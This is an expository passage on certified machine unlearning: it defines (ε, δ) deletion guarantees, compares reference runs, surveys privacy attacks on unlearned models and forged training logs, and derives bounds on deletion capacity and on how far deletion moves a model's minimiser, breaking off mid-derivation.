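# Machine unlearning with (ε, δ) guarantees: what they promise and what they cost in accuracy

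## Deleting data from a trained model: the setting and the terms

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it looks as though training had never used certain examples. The sure way to do this is to discard the model and train a new one without them. Approximate unlearning takes less computation. An algorithm edits the existing model, usually adding random noise, and comes with a proof that the result is statistically hard to distinguish from a model that never depended on the deleted data. Two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), limit how much the two can differ statistically. Smaller values mean a stronger guarantee, and zero for both means no difference at all. Noise and missing data both tend to make a model less accurate, and much of the theory concerns how much accuracy must be lost.

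### Why erasing the record is not enough

A trained model is a list of numbers, its parameters, which a training algorithm computed from data. Deleting a row from the database afterwards does not change those numbers. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) points out that they change only if someone retrains the model. It also notes that a model can reproduce training data even though it stores no records as such, and gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which produced accurate addresses and phone numbers.

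An average is the simplest model that can still reveal information about data after the data is deleted. Suppose ten people each report a number between 0 and 1, and the model is the mean of their answers, 0.5. Two of them, who answered 0.9 and 0.7, ask for deletion, and the operator deletes their rows but leaves the published mean at 0.5. Anyone who knows the other eight answers, which add up to 3.4, can subtract 3.4 from 10 × 0.5 and learn that the two deleted answers add up to 1.6.

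The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation made the question a legal one. Its Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges organisations to erase a person's data without undue delay on certain grounds. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), lists this right among the data rights people exercise most often. According to the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, regulators might order a developer that trained a model on unlawfully processed data to erase the dataset or retrain the model.

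### Train, receive a request, update, release

The usual formal set-up comes from Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*. It has four steps.

1. A learning algorithm takes a training set S of n points and returns parameters w, a vector of d numbers. It may also store side information, meaning anything besides the model that could help with later deletions.
2. A request arrives to delete a set U of at most m training points, the deletion set.
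3. An unlearning algorithm takes U, the current parameters and the side information, and computes new parameters.
4. The operator releases the new parameters in place of the old ones.

Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the released model resembles what a reference run would have produced. The reference run applies the same procedure to the retained data alone, written S∖U, with nothing to delete. Training often involves chance, such as in the starting parameters or the order of the examples, so the comparison is between two probability distributions over models.

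For the mean, step 3 is easy. If ŵ is the old mean, the new one is

(n·ŵ − sum of the deleted points) / (n − m).

In the example this gives (5 − 1.6)/8 = 0.425, which is the mean of the eight retained answers. The operator needs only the old mean, the count and the two points to delete. The output is the same as after retraining from scratch, so this is exact unlearning, with ε = δ = 0.

Few models allow such a shortcut, and for the rest, exact deletion generally means retraining. Sekhari and colleagues point out that training a modern model can take weeks and cost millions, and that even reading through the retained data once may be too slow if requests keep coming. The operator must also store the whole training set. They add that backup models, each trained without certain points, would give quick answers, but the number of backups grows with the size of the data. Huang and Canonne (2023),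 in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, note that a company that keeps everyone's data indefinitely so that it can honour deletion requests leaves all of that data open to a breach.

Approximate unlearning gives up exact equality to avoid these drawbacks. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on keeping knowledge in models or removing it, separates approximate methods that have a certificate of statistical indistinguishability from those without one. An (ε, δ) guarantee is such a certificate. Fine-tuning a model until it performs badly on the deleted examples, without a proof, is an uncertified method.

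### From exact deletion to a probabilistic promise

The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They wanted to protect privacy, repair malware detectors after an attacker had planted misleading samples in the training data, and clear wrong entries out of recommendation systems. Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that it uses the data only through a small number of sums. A mean, for example, needs only one. To unlearn a record, the system subtracts the record's contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining on a real dataset took over a day, while the subtraction took less than a second. The method works only for algorithms that can be rewritten this way, which generally excludes training that proceeds by many small steps, each dependent on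 the one before.

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) was prompted by an email from UK Biobank, a medical and genetic database with half a million participants, telling researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. The paper defined deletion for randomised algorithms as requiring the updated model and the retrained model to have the same probability distribution. It gave two algorithms that met this standard for k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups around central points. On average across six datasets, they ran over 100 times faster than the usual method.

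The appendix to Ginart and colleagues' paper relaxed the standard by requiring only that the updated model's probability of falling in any given set of models be at most a fixed multiple of the retrained model's. Ginart and colleagues acknowledged that, because this condition ran in only one direction, some outcomes of retraining might never occur after an update, and an observer who saw one would know that the model had been retrained. The later definition by Sekhari and colleagues bounds the probabilities in both directions and allows a small additive slack δ.

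The purpose also changed. Ginart and colleagues held that data deletion is a challenge only because computation is limited, since anyone with unlimited computing power could retrain. Sekhari and colleagues also asked how well the model performs on new data after unlearning, and how many points an operator can delete before that performance falls too far (the deletion capacity). Retraining discards what the model learned from the deleted points, but an approximate method might keep a little of it. In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) examined whether this gives approximate methods a meaningful advantage.

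### Loss and risk

The definition of performance starts with a loss f(w, z), which measures how badly parameters w fit one example z. For estimating a mean, the natural choice is f(w, z) = ½‖w − z‖², half the squared distance from the estimate w to the data point z.

Empirical risk is the average loss on the data in hand:

F̂(w) = (1/n) · [f(w, z₁) + … + f(w, zₙ)].

The parameters with the lowest empirical risk are the empirical minimiser, ŵ. With the squared-distance loss, ŵ is the ordinary average of the points.

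Population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the data:

F(w) = E[f(w, z)].

The population risk is, roughly, the average loss over all the examples the model might meet in future. Nobody can compute it directly, because the distribution of those examples is unknown and the training set is only a sample from it.

Excess population risk is F(w) − F*, where F* is the lowest population risk that any parameter choice attains. Subtracting F* removes the unavoidable loss, which arises because people's answers vary and no single number fits them all.

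For the mean, this quantity has a simple form. Let w* be the true mean of the distribution. Write w − z as (w − w*) + (w* − z), square it, and average over z. The cross term vanishes because z averages to w*, and what remains is

F(w) − F* = ½‖w − w*‖².

Excess population risk is therefore half the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean. Suppose the true mean in the ten-person example is 0.5. The updated value, 0.425, fits the eight retained answers as well as any number can, so its excess empirical risk is zero. Its excess population risk is ½ × 0.075², or about 0.0028, so a method that fits the retained data perfectly by this measure can still lose accuracy on new data.

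### The shape of the loss

Proofs about unlearning must bound how far the best parameters can move when some data are deleted, which depends on the shape of the loss. In the table, f is the loss on a single example, w and u are any two parameter choices, and ∇f is the gradient of f (the vector of slopes, one per parameter).

| Term | Formula | Picture | For the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | f(tw + (1−t)u) ≤ t·f(w) + (1−t)·f(u), for t from 0 to 1 | A straight line between two points of the graph never dips below the graph | Yes |
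| μ-strongly convex | f(u) ≥ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), u − w⟩ + (μ/2)‖u − w‖² | A bowl at least as curved as a parabola of curvature μ | μ = 1 |
| L-Lipschitz | f(w) − f(u) ≤ L‖w − u‖ | A slope never steeper than L | L = 2, if w and z lie in a ball of radius 1 |
| β-smooth | f(u) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), u − w⟩ + (β/2)‖u − w‖² | A bowl no more curved than a parabola of curvature β | β = 1 |
| Hessian | ∇²f(w), the d × d matrix of second derivatives | How fast the slope changes in each direction | The identity matrix |
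| M-Lipschitz Hessian | ‖∇²f(w) − ∇²f(u)‖ ≤ M‖w − u‖ | Curvature that changes only gradually | M = 0 |

The ratio κ = β/μ is the condition number. It is 1 for a perfectly round bowl, such as the loss for the mean, and large for a long narrow valley, where finding the bottom takes more computation.

A strongly convex loss cannot satisfy the Lipschitz condition over an unbounded parameter space. It grows at least as fast as a parabola, so far from its minimum its slope exceeds any fixed L. Regehr and colleagues therefore restrict the parameters to a region of finite diameter, and the table gives L for the mean only inside a ball for the same reason.

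Together the two conditions limit the influence of any one record. Each example pulls on the parameters with a force of at most L, and the curvature μ resists the pull. For the mean one can work out the movement exactly. Deleting m of n points shifts the empirical minimiser by

(m/n) × (mean of the retained points − mean of the deleted points).

In the example, the mean changes by 0.2 × (0.425 − 0.8) = −0.075, from 0.5 to 0.425. If all the data lie between 0 and 1, deleting m points cannot move the mean by more than m/n.

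### Differential privacy and the Gaussian mechanism

The (ε, δ) language comes from differential privacy, an older standard for computing on sensitive data. In the form that Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, use, a randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record and for every set E of possible outputs,

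Pr[A(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Under differential privacy, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether a given person's record was in the data. At ε = 1, adding or removing one record makes no event more than about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the slack δ. This guarantee covers everyone in the dataset from the start, whereas an unlearning guarantee covers only the people who ask for deletion, and the algorithm takes the records to be deleted as input.

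The standard way to meet the definition is output perturbation, which means computing the answer and then adding random noise to it. In the Gaussian mechanism the noise is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Its size depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest distance by which the noiseless answer can move when one record changes. The classical rule is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

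It holds for ε and δ between 0 and 1, and by continuity at ε = 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.84 times Δ.

*Lecture 3* (Liu, 2026), a set of university notes, explains the rule with two overlapping bell curves, one for each dataset, whose centres are at most Δ apart. Where both curves are high, an output is almost equally likely under either, so it is weak evidence about which dataset produced it. Far out in the tails, which δ is meant to cover, one curve is many times higher than the other, so an output there is strong evidence. The logarithm of the ratio of the two heights measures this evidence. It is normally distributed, with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and standard deviation Δ/σ. For σ = 4.84Δ, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the logarithm exceeds ε = 1 only about once in a million draws, compared with the ten in a million that δ allows.

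The rule therefore adds more noise than it needs to. Balle and Wang derived the exact condition, which holds for every ε ≥ 0. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, it is

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

Solving it numerically for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 gives σ of about 3.73Δ. They also showed that the classical 1/ε scaling cannot hold for large ε, because σ must stay above Δ/√(2ε) for the small δ used in practice. Most unlearning papers keep the classical rule because it is easy to use in proofs.

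Unlearning uses the same mechanism, but in the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, Δ bounds the gap between the updated parameters and the ones retraining would have given. Noise scaled to Δ hides that gap. The loss in accuracy grows with the number of parameters, d, because each parameter gets its own noise and the expected squared length of the noise vector is dσ². For the mean, this adds dσ²/2 to the excess population risk, or about 1,170Δ² with 100 parameters and σ = 4.84Δ. Halving Δ cuts the added risk to a quarter, so it helps to bring the update as close as possible to the retrained parameters before adding noise.

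## What an (ε, δ) guarantee promises and what it leaves out

The formal definition behind these noise levels comes from Sekhari and colleagues. Write A for the learning algorithm, Ā for the unlearning algorithm and T(S) for the side information that the operator keeps after training on S. The pair (A, Ā) is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset S of n points, every deletion set U of at most m of them and every set W of possible models,

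Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W] + δ

and

Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] + δ.

The left side of the first inequality describes unlearning, and the right side describes the reference run, in which the unlearning algorithm receives an empty request, ∅. All the randomness comes from the algorithms. The condition must hold for every dataset, so it covers unusual records as well as typical ones. It does not cover requests that someone chooses after seeing an earlier model. The guarantee applies to the deletion set as a whole, so if U has 1,000 points, ε and δ limit what anyone can infer about all 1,000 together.

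The definition compares probabilities because an unlearned model can have nearly the same parameters as a retrained one and still reveal the deleted data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with d weights and d training examples, where example i has the label i and affects only weight i. If all weights start at zero, training moves weight 7 only when example 7 is in the data. Suppose an unlearning method then shrinks weight 7 to 0.001. The result is within 0.001 of the retrained model, but anyone who sees that weight 7 is not zero knows that example 7 was in the data. Weight 7 is non-zero with probability 1 after unlearning and probability 0 after retraining without example 7, so the inequalities fail for every δ below 1. Adding random noise several times larger than 0.001 to the weights would hide the difference.

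### How often an observer can guess right

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, read the guarantee as a limit on a statistical test. An observer sees a model and must decide whether it came from unlearning or from the reference run. Any fixed strategy amounts to choosing a set W and answering "unlearned" whenever the model falls in W. Let p be the probability of a false positive, meaning that the reference run lands in W, and t the probability of a true positive. The first inequality gives

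t ≤ e^ε · p + δ,

and the second, applied to the models outside W, gives

t ≤ 1 − (1 − δ − p)/e^ε.

If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, an observer who tolerates a 1% false-positive rate can detect at most about 2.7% of unlearned models. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the observer is right at most 73% of the time. This maximum occurs where the two limits meet, at p = 0.27 and t = 0.73. For any ε with negligible δ, the maximum is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

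| ε | Highest success rate at even prior odds | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 50 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

At ε = 50, the bound allows an observer to be wrong only about twice in 10²² guesses. A method with such an ε may leak far less, but its proof provides no evidence that it does.

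Observers start with different odds that the model once used the deleted data, depending on what else they know. When δ is negligible, the guarantee means that seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, someone who put the chance at 10% could raise it to about 23%.

The allowance δ covers outright failures. An algorithm that unlearned perfectly but published the whole deletion set once in 100,000 runs would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. Gaussian noise has no such failures. At σ = 3.73Δ, the smallest noise that meets ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best possible observer, starting from even odds, is right only about 55% of the time. The pair (ε, δ) therefore understates the protection of Gaussian noise, and Pandey and colleagues propose a Gaussian version of the definition that directly follows that noise's error curve.

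### Three choices of reference run

Sekhari and colleagues' reference run is one of several in use. Ginart and colleagues and Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with A(S∖U), the learner's own output on the retained data. This comparison has a natural meaning, since the released model then looks like the product of ordinary training, but it requires noise during training. An unlearning algorithm that only gets close to the retrained parameters must add noise to hide the remaining error, and its noisy output can resemble the learner's output only if that output is noisy too. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the training loss, which shifts the minimiser by a random amount. They can omit this term for least-squares regression, where their update is exact. Sekhari and colleagues object that training with noise makes a model less accurate even if nobody asks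 for deletion.

With the empty-request reference, the learner doesn't need to add noise, because Ā adds it in both runs. An operator can therefore offer the noiseless model until the first deletion request arrives. But the guarantee is weaker, because someone who knows the retained data could train on it, see that the released model differs from the result, and conclude that the operator has processed some deletion.

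This reference also allows useless algorithms. If Ā returns all zeros whatever its input, both inequalities hold with ε = δ = 0. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) note in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* that an operator who outputs a model independent of the data can handle as many deletions as required under any time budget. A guarantee is therefore informative only together with a bound on excess risk. Less obviously, the definition also allows a useful algorithm to stay near the minimiser of the full dataset.

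In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) require only that the unlearned model resemble the output of some certifying algorithm that has no access to the deletion set. This algorithm has to exist, but nobody has to run it.

| Source | Reference run | Where the noise goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ginart and colleagues; Guo and colleagues | The learner, on the retained data | Into training, unless the update is exact |
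| Sekhari and colleagues | The learner on the retained data, then the unlearner with an empty request | Into the unlearning step |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Any algorithm that uses the retained data alone | Into the unlearning step; training is unrestricted |

Under all three versions, the released model can depend only weakly on what the deleted records contained. Suppose two training sets have the same retained data but different deletion sets. After unlearning, both models resemble the same reference run, so they also resemble each other, with 2ε in place of ε and (1 + e^ε)δ in place of δ.

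### The Rényi version

Allouah and colleagues state the guarantee through the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a power of the ratio between their probabilities. For P, the distribution of the unlearned model, Q, that of the reference run, and an order q > 1, it is

D_q(P‖Q) = (1/(q − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^q].

Their definition uses the empty-request reference and requires D_q(P‖Q) ≤ ρ. (They write ε for this bound, but it is a different quantity from the ε above.)

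A bound on an average limits how often the ratio can be large. By Markov's inequality, the probability under P that P/Q exceeds e^ε is at most e^((q−1)(ρ−ε)). Setting this equal to δ gives the conversion

ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(q − 1).

For Gaussian noise, ρ = qΔ²/(2σ²). With the classical noise level σ = 4.84Δ and δ = 0.00001, the best order is q ≈ 24, which gives ε ≈ 1.01, almost the same as the classical rule gives. The converted bound covers one of Sekhari and colleagues' two inequalities. The other needs the divergence with P and Q exchanged, which is equal to the first when both distributions are Gaussians with the same σ. Rényi bounds are convenient for algorithms that add noise at many successive steps, and Koloskova and colleagues use them for this purpose.

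### Retained records and earlier models

The guarantee covers only the deletion set, so Koloskova and colleagues describe that set as private and the retained data as public. Ginart and colleagues point out that an algorithm could print its whole dataset and still support perfect deletion, by printing it again without the deleted record. A nearest-neighbour classifier is similar because it stores its training examples and labels a new case by looking up the most similar one. Guo and colleagues note that this classifier is not differentially private, although removing an example from it is trivial and exact.

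Retained records can also reveal information about a deleted one. If one of two siblings withdraws from a genetic database, the other's genome still reveals much about the sibling who withdrew, and a model retrained on it may too. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) observe in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* that retraining is a reasonable standard of privacy only if the retained data contain little information about the deleted people.

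The guarantee protects even less when someone has kept a copy of the earlier model. In the ten-person example, the published mean went from 0.5 to 0.425 when two people left. Anyone who has both means and both head counts can compute 10 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.425 = 1.6, the sum of the two deleted answers, even though the unlearning was exact (ε = δ = 0). Before the deletion, they would have needed to know the other eight answers to find that sum. If only one person had left, the same subtraction would give that person's exact answer.

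The definition allows this because it covers only the new model, and the reference run includes no earlier model trained on the deleted data. Adding noise may not help either, because the noise only has to hide the gap between the unlearned and retrained parameters, which can be much smaller than the shift the deletion causes. For the mean, the gap is zero, so the operator adds no noise.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, used an attack of this kind on linear regression and recovered the deleted point almost perfectly. They extended the attack to other losses and architectures, and it worked on both tabular and image data. They argue that models this simple might have raised no privacy concern if they had not been updated to delete the point.

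Attackers who see only a model's predictions can also exploit the comparison between the original and unlearned models. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), the attacker trains stand-in models, including some that have unlearned records, then uses them to train a classifier that recognises traces of a deletion in the two models' outputs. In tests on five real-world datasets, this attack often beat ordinary membership inference, especially on models that generalise well. It also worked when the operator deleted a group of records together or added new ones at the same time.

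Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) combined the old and new models' confidence to identify retained records better than existing attacks. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning algorithms on six datasets and found that unlearning can make retained records easier to identify. Differentially private training would limit this leakage, but the unlearning definition does not require it.

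### Why the parameters cannot prove that unlearning took place

A person who asks for deletion may also want evidence that it happened. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that neither the final parameters nor a training log can provide it. Their argument concerns minibatch gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, in which each step follows the average gradient over a small batch of examples. Different batches can have almost the same average gradient, so a dishonest operator can replace each logged batch that contained the deleted point with one that lacks it but gives nearly the same step. This substitution, which Thudi and colleagues call forging, leaves the model unchanged but produces a plausible log of a run that never used the deleted data.

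They tested the attack on LeNet-5, a small neural network, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a sample of training steps that had used the deleted point, they drew random batches from the other data and kept the batch that produced parameters closest to the original result. With batches of 1,000 examples, the parameters differed by about one millionth. The difference stayed below one ten-thousandth when they drew from only a sixtieth of the data. Larger batches made forging easier, as their theory predicts, because averages over many examples vary less. They call these results initial and concede that some ways of checking a log might catch this attack.

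Thudi and colleagues conclude from this that approximate unlearning is ill-defined when it is defined through parameters, because an operator could change nothing and claim success. This is true of any definition that requires only that the retained data could have produced the model. An (ε, δ) guarantee is stricter. The reference run must produce the same models about as often as unlearning does, and an operator who changes nothing will generally fail this condition. Thudi and colleagues answer that one could adjust how often training draws each batch until the two distributions match. But the operator would have to work out those frequencies from runs that used the deleted point, so the adjusted procedure would not be a run on the retained data alone.

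The practical objection from Thudi and colleagues still holds. The guarantee is a property of an algorithm, and a released model is a single draw from that algorithm, so nobody can determine a probability from the model alone. They accept that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, but someone must still verify that the operator ran the certified algorithm. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a computer performed a stated calculation. An operator could still search for substitute batches first and then prove that it ran the algorithm honestly on them, so an auditor would also have to control where the data came from. Because checking may take more resources than an ordinary user has, Thudi and colleagues suggest that a trusted regulator could do it.

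### Protecting what the system stores

The two inequalities constrain the released model but not the side information T(S), so an operator could keep every deleted record in T(S) and still satisfy them. This makes the definition too weak to protect against an attacker who breaks into the system. Lu and colleagues argue that it is also too strong, because it protects against an observer who knows all the retained data, including records that the system discarded long ago.

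One example is a learner that trains on a random subset C of the data and throws the rest away. When a deletion request arrives, it retrains on C without the deleted points, so nothing left in the system depends on them. Yet the procedure fails the usual definition of unlearning, because a fresh run on the original data minus the deleted points would draw a full-sized subset, while C is now smaller.

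System-aware unlearning is an alternative definition that covers the whole state of the system after deletion: the model, any stored examples and any saved statistics. It requires every training set S to have a subset S′, chosen without regard to the deleted points U, such that the state after training on S and deleting U is (ε, δ)-close to the state after training on S′∖U with no deletion request. If S′ = S and the state is just the model, this is the usual definition. A smaller S′ makes the condition easier to meet. It does not expose more about the deleted points, because S′∖U is a subset of S∖U and so cannot contain more information about U.

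Their main algorithm learns a linear classifier and aims to store few examples.

1. It goes through the training points in order and keeps a point x only if xᵀB⁻¹x > n^(−s). Here B is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over the points kept so far, and s is a setting between 0 and 1. The test is met when the kept points do not yet cover the direction of x well.
2. It fits the classifier to the kept points and discards the others.
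3. If someone asks to delete a discarded point, it does nothing. If the point was kept, it subtracts that point's contribution and recomputes the classifier, in about d² operations.

Deleting a kept point cannot improve coverage of the remaining directions, so every other kept point would still pass the test. The state after deletion is therefore the same as after a fresh run on the remaining kept points, and ε = δ = 0. The method does not meet the usual definition, because a discarded point might have passed the test if the deleted point had never been there.

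The gain is in storage and time. Lu and colleagues cite a proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2025) that exact unlearning of linear classifiers under the usual definition requires storing the entire dataset. Their own algorithm stores on the order of d·n^s·log n points. With n = 100,000, d = 100 and constants ignored, it stores about 11,500 points at s = 0.2 but more than the whole dataset at s = 0.5, so the theoretical saving depends on the setting. A larger s lets the classifier withstand more deletions of stored points but raises the bound on its excess risk.

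In an experiment with 249,215 purchase records, the algorithm stored 13.1% of the data and processed 80,000 deletions in 58 seconds, compared with 579 seconds for exact retraining. Its accuracy was comparable to that of retraining, even after more deletions than the theory covers. On an artificial dataset with two well-separated classes, it stored 0.6% of the data and took half a second, compared with 27 seconds for retraining.

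The protection depends on the attacker not knowing the discarded records. An attacker who got them from another source, such as a public dataset, could rerun the selection and notice that the system is missing a point it would have kept if the deleted one had never existed. The new definition also does not cover an attacker who saved the model before the deletion.

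## How lost accuracy is measured, and what retraining itself costs

One can judge an unlearned model by its fit to the retained data or by its performance on new data. Earlier theoretical work mostly measured fit to the retained data, but Sekhari and colleagues used coin flips to show that this measure can be very misleading.

### A perfect fit to the wrong data

Suppose n people each flip a fair coin and report 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The model is the mean of the reports, and the best possible answer is ½. Then m people who reported 1 ask for deletion, and nobody else does. The operator updates the mean exactly, as in the ten-person example, so no other number fits the retained reports better. But if half of the original reports were heads, the estimate has moved from ½ to

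(n/2 − m)/(n − m) = ½ − m/(2(n − m)).

The error is of order m/n. With 100,000 flips and 1,000 deletions of heads, the estimate falls to about 0.495. If all 50,000 people who flipped heads leave, it falls to 0. The empirical risk is then also 0, because every retained report is a 0. But the coin is still fair, so the excess population risk is ½ × (½)² = 0.125.

If accuracy is measured only by empirical risk, the operator could delete all but one of the reports with no measured loss of accuracy. Sekhari and colleagues therefore warn that a guarantee about training loss can be vacuous for unseen data. The update is correct, but the retained reports are no longer a random sample of coin flips, and exact unlearning gives the same result as training on those reports alone.

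### Deletion capacity

To measure what matters for new data, Sekhari and colleagues defined the deletion capacity of a learning algorithm A and an unlearning algorithm Ā as the largest m for which

E[ max over U ⊆ S, |U| ≤ m, of F(Ā(U, A(S), T(S))) − F* ] ≤ 0.01.

The maximum is inside the expectation, so an adversary sees the whole dataset S before choosing the deletion set U that does the most harm. The expectation averages over datasets and the algorithms' randomness. If the adversary had to choose the rows before the data was collected (the first 1,000, for example), deleting them would do no more harm than deleting random rows.

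The threshold of 0.01 is arbitrary, and Allouah and colleagues replace it with a general tolerance α. They also define a computational deletion capacity, the largest number of deletions an operator can process within a given time limit. They point out that an operator with no time limit could retrain.

Random deletions reduce accuracy far less than chosen ones. After m random deletions, the remaining n − m points are still an independent sample from the original distribution, so accuracy falls only because the sample is smaller. For the coin, the expected excess population risk rises from 1/(8n) to 1/(8(n − m)). With 1,000 random deletions out of 100,000 points, the risk increases by 1% from about 0.00000125. Deleting 1,000 heads instead adds about 0.0000128, or ten times the original risk.

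Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that researchers often test unlearning methods on uniformly random deletions, although real requests will depend on the people who make them and on the data. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-category collection, then deleted 9,000 pictures and retrained. After random deletions, the model classified 83.2% of test images correctly. When they instead deleted the 9,000 pictures that seemed to contribute most to accuracy, the figure was 81.6%. When they recalculated those contributions after each batch of 1,000 deletions, it fell to 62.7%.

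Under retraining, the final model depends only on which pictures are gone. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that someone who knows the whole dataset can therefore do as much damage with a single request, fixed in advance, as by recalculating. The maximum in the definition of deletion capacity already covers recalculation, and the worst set of 9,000 may do more damage than the one they found. They tested one architecture on one dataset and had to approximate each picture's contribution, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings.

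People acting alone rarely know enough to find the worst set of records to delete. Cianfarani and Cohen illustrate this with a population of two equally common groups. The model memorises one label per group and guesses at random for any group missing from the data, so deletions do harm only if they remove a whole group. The deletion budget is half the expected size of the dataset, which is often large enough to remove the smaller group but not the larger. In large datasets, the expected error rises to 3/16 if requesters can count both groups before choosing which to delete, and to 1/8 if they must guess which is smaller. The worst case is therefore most relevant where people can coordinate, or where one party controls many records.

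### Why no method can delete more than a constant fraction

Sekhari and colleagues proved that chosen deletions limit every unlearning method, not just retraining. For ε = 1 and δ up to 0.005, there is a 4-Lipschitz, 1-strongly convex loss for which every method has a deletion capacity of at most cn on some distribution, where c is a constant below 1. This holds even if the unlearning algorithm can read all the retained data.

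Their proof uses two overlapping uniform distributions, but two biased coins show the idea with simpler numbers. The loss is (w − z)², so excess population risk is the squared distance between w and the true mean, and the threshold of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.1.

Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time and coin B 40%. In 100,000 flips, A gives about 60,000 heads and B about 40,000. If the adversary deletes 20,000 heads from A's data or 20,000 tails from B's, about 40,000 heads and 40,000 tails remain, and a few hundred more deletions even out the chance variation. The reference run uses only the retained data, so it behaves identically in the two cases, and exact unlearning has to match it in both. The best single estimate for both coins is 0.5, which is off by 0.1 for each, the full tolerance. If the adversary can delete more than a fifth of the data, the coins can be further apart,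 and the error of exact unlearning must exceed the tolerance for at least one of them.

Approximate unlearning loosens this limit but does not remove it. At ε = 1, each possible output must keep at least e^(−1), or 37%, of its probability in the reference run, apart from a small correction for δ. The average excess risk over the two coins is therefore at least 37% of the compromise's excess risk. When δ is negligible, the limit rises from a fifth of the data to about a third.

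For a tolerance α, the same calculation for exact unlearning gives a limit of 2n√α deletions. Allouah and colleagues obtain the order of this limit, n√α, from earlier work in robust statistics on how well anyone can estimate a mean when an adversary has tampered with the sample.

### How far deletion can move the minimiser

These limits apply to the worst distributions. An upper bound on the accuracy lost by retraining requires a bound on how far the empirical minimiser can move when m points are deleted. Let ŵ minimise the average loss on all n points, and let ŵ′ minimise it on the n − m retained points. The argument, a variant of one by Sekhari and colleagues, compares the total loss G on the retained points at ŵ and ŵ′.

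Strong convexity gives a lower bound on the difference. Each retained point contributes a curvature of at least μ, and ŵ′ is the lowest point of G, so moving away from it to ŵ must raise the total by at least

G(ŵ) − G(ŵ′) ≥ (μ(n − m)/2) · ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖².

For an upper bound, write the retained total as the total over all n points minus the total over the deleted ones. The total over all n points is no higher at ŵ than at ŵ′, because ŵ minimises it. Only the m deleted points can therefore make G larger at ŵ. By the Lipschitz condition, each of them changes by at most L times the distance:

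G(ŵ) − G(ŵ′) ≤ mL · ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖.

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by the distance gives the stability bound:

‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ ≤ 2Lm/(μ(n − m)).

Without a finite L, one extreme record could move the minimiser any distance. Strong convexity is also needed, because the loss on the retained points might otherwise be almost flat in some direction, and the minimiser could then move far along it.

Sekhari and colleagues apply strong convexity to the full dataset instead, which gives n in place of n − m. With 1% of the data deleted, the two bounds differ by 1%. Both hold without assumptions about where the data came from, and for every deletion set, including the one an adversary would choose. For the coin, with L = μ = 1, the n − m bound is 0.0202, four times the actual movement of 0.00505.

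### The retraining rate

Regehr and colleagues say their 2026 paper is the first to publish a bound on the excess population risk of retraining from scratch, although retraining is the obvious baseline. They derive the bound by measuring how far the retrained parameters ŵ′ are from w*, the parameters with the lowest population risk, and converting that distance into excess risk.

The conversion needs smoothness. At w* the population risk is flat (they assume that its gradient there is zero), and β limits how quickly it can curve upwards:

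F(ŵ′) − F* ≤ (β/2) · ‖ŵ′ − w*‖².

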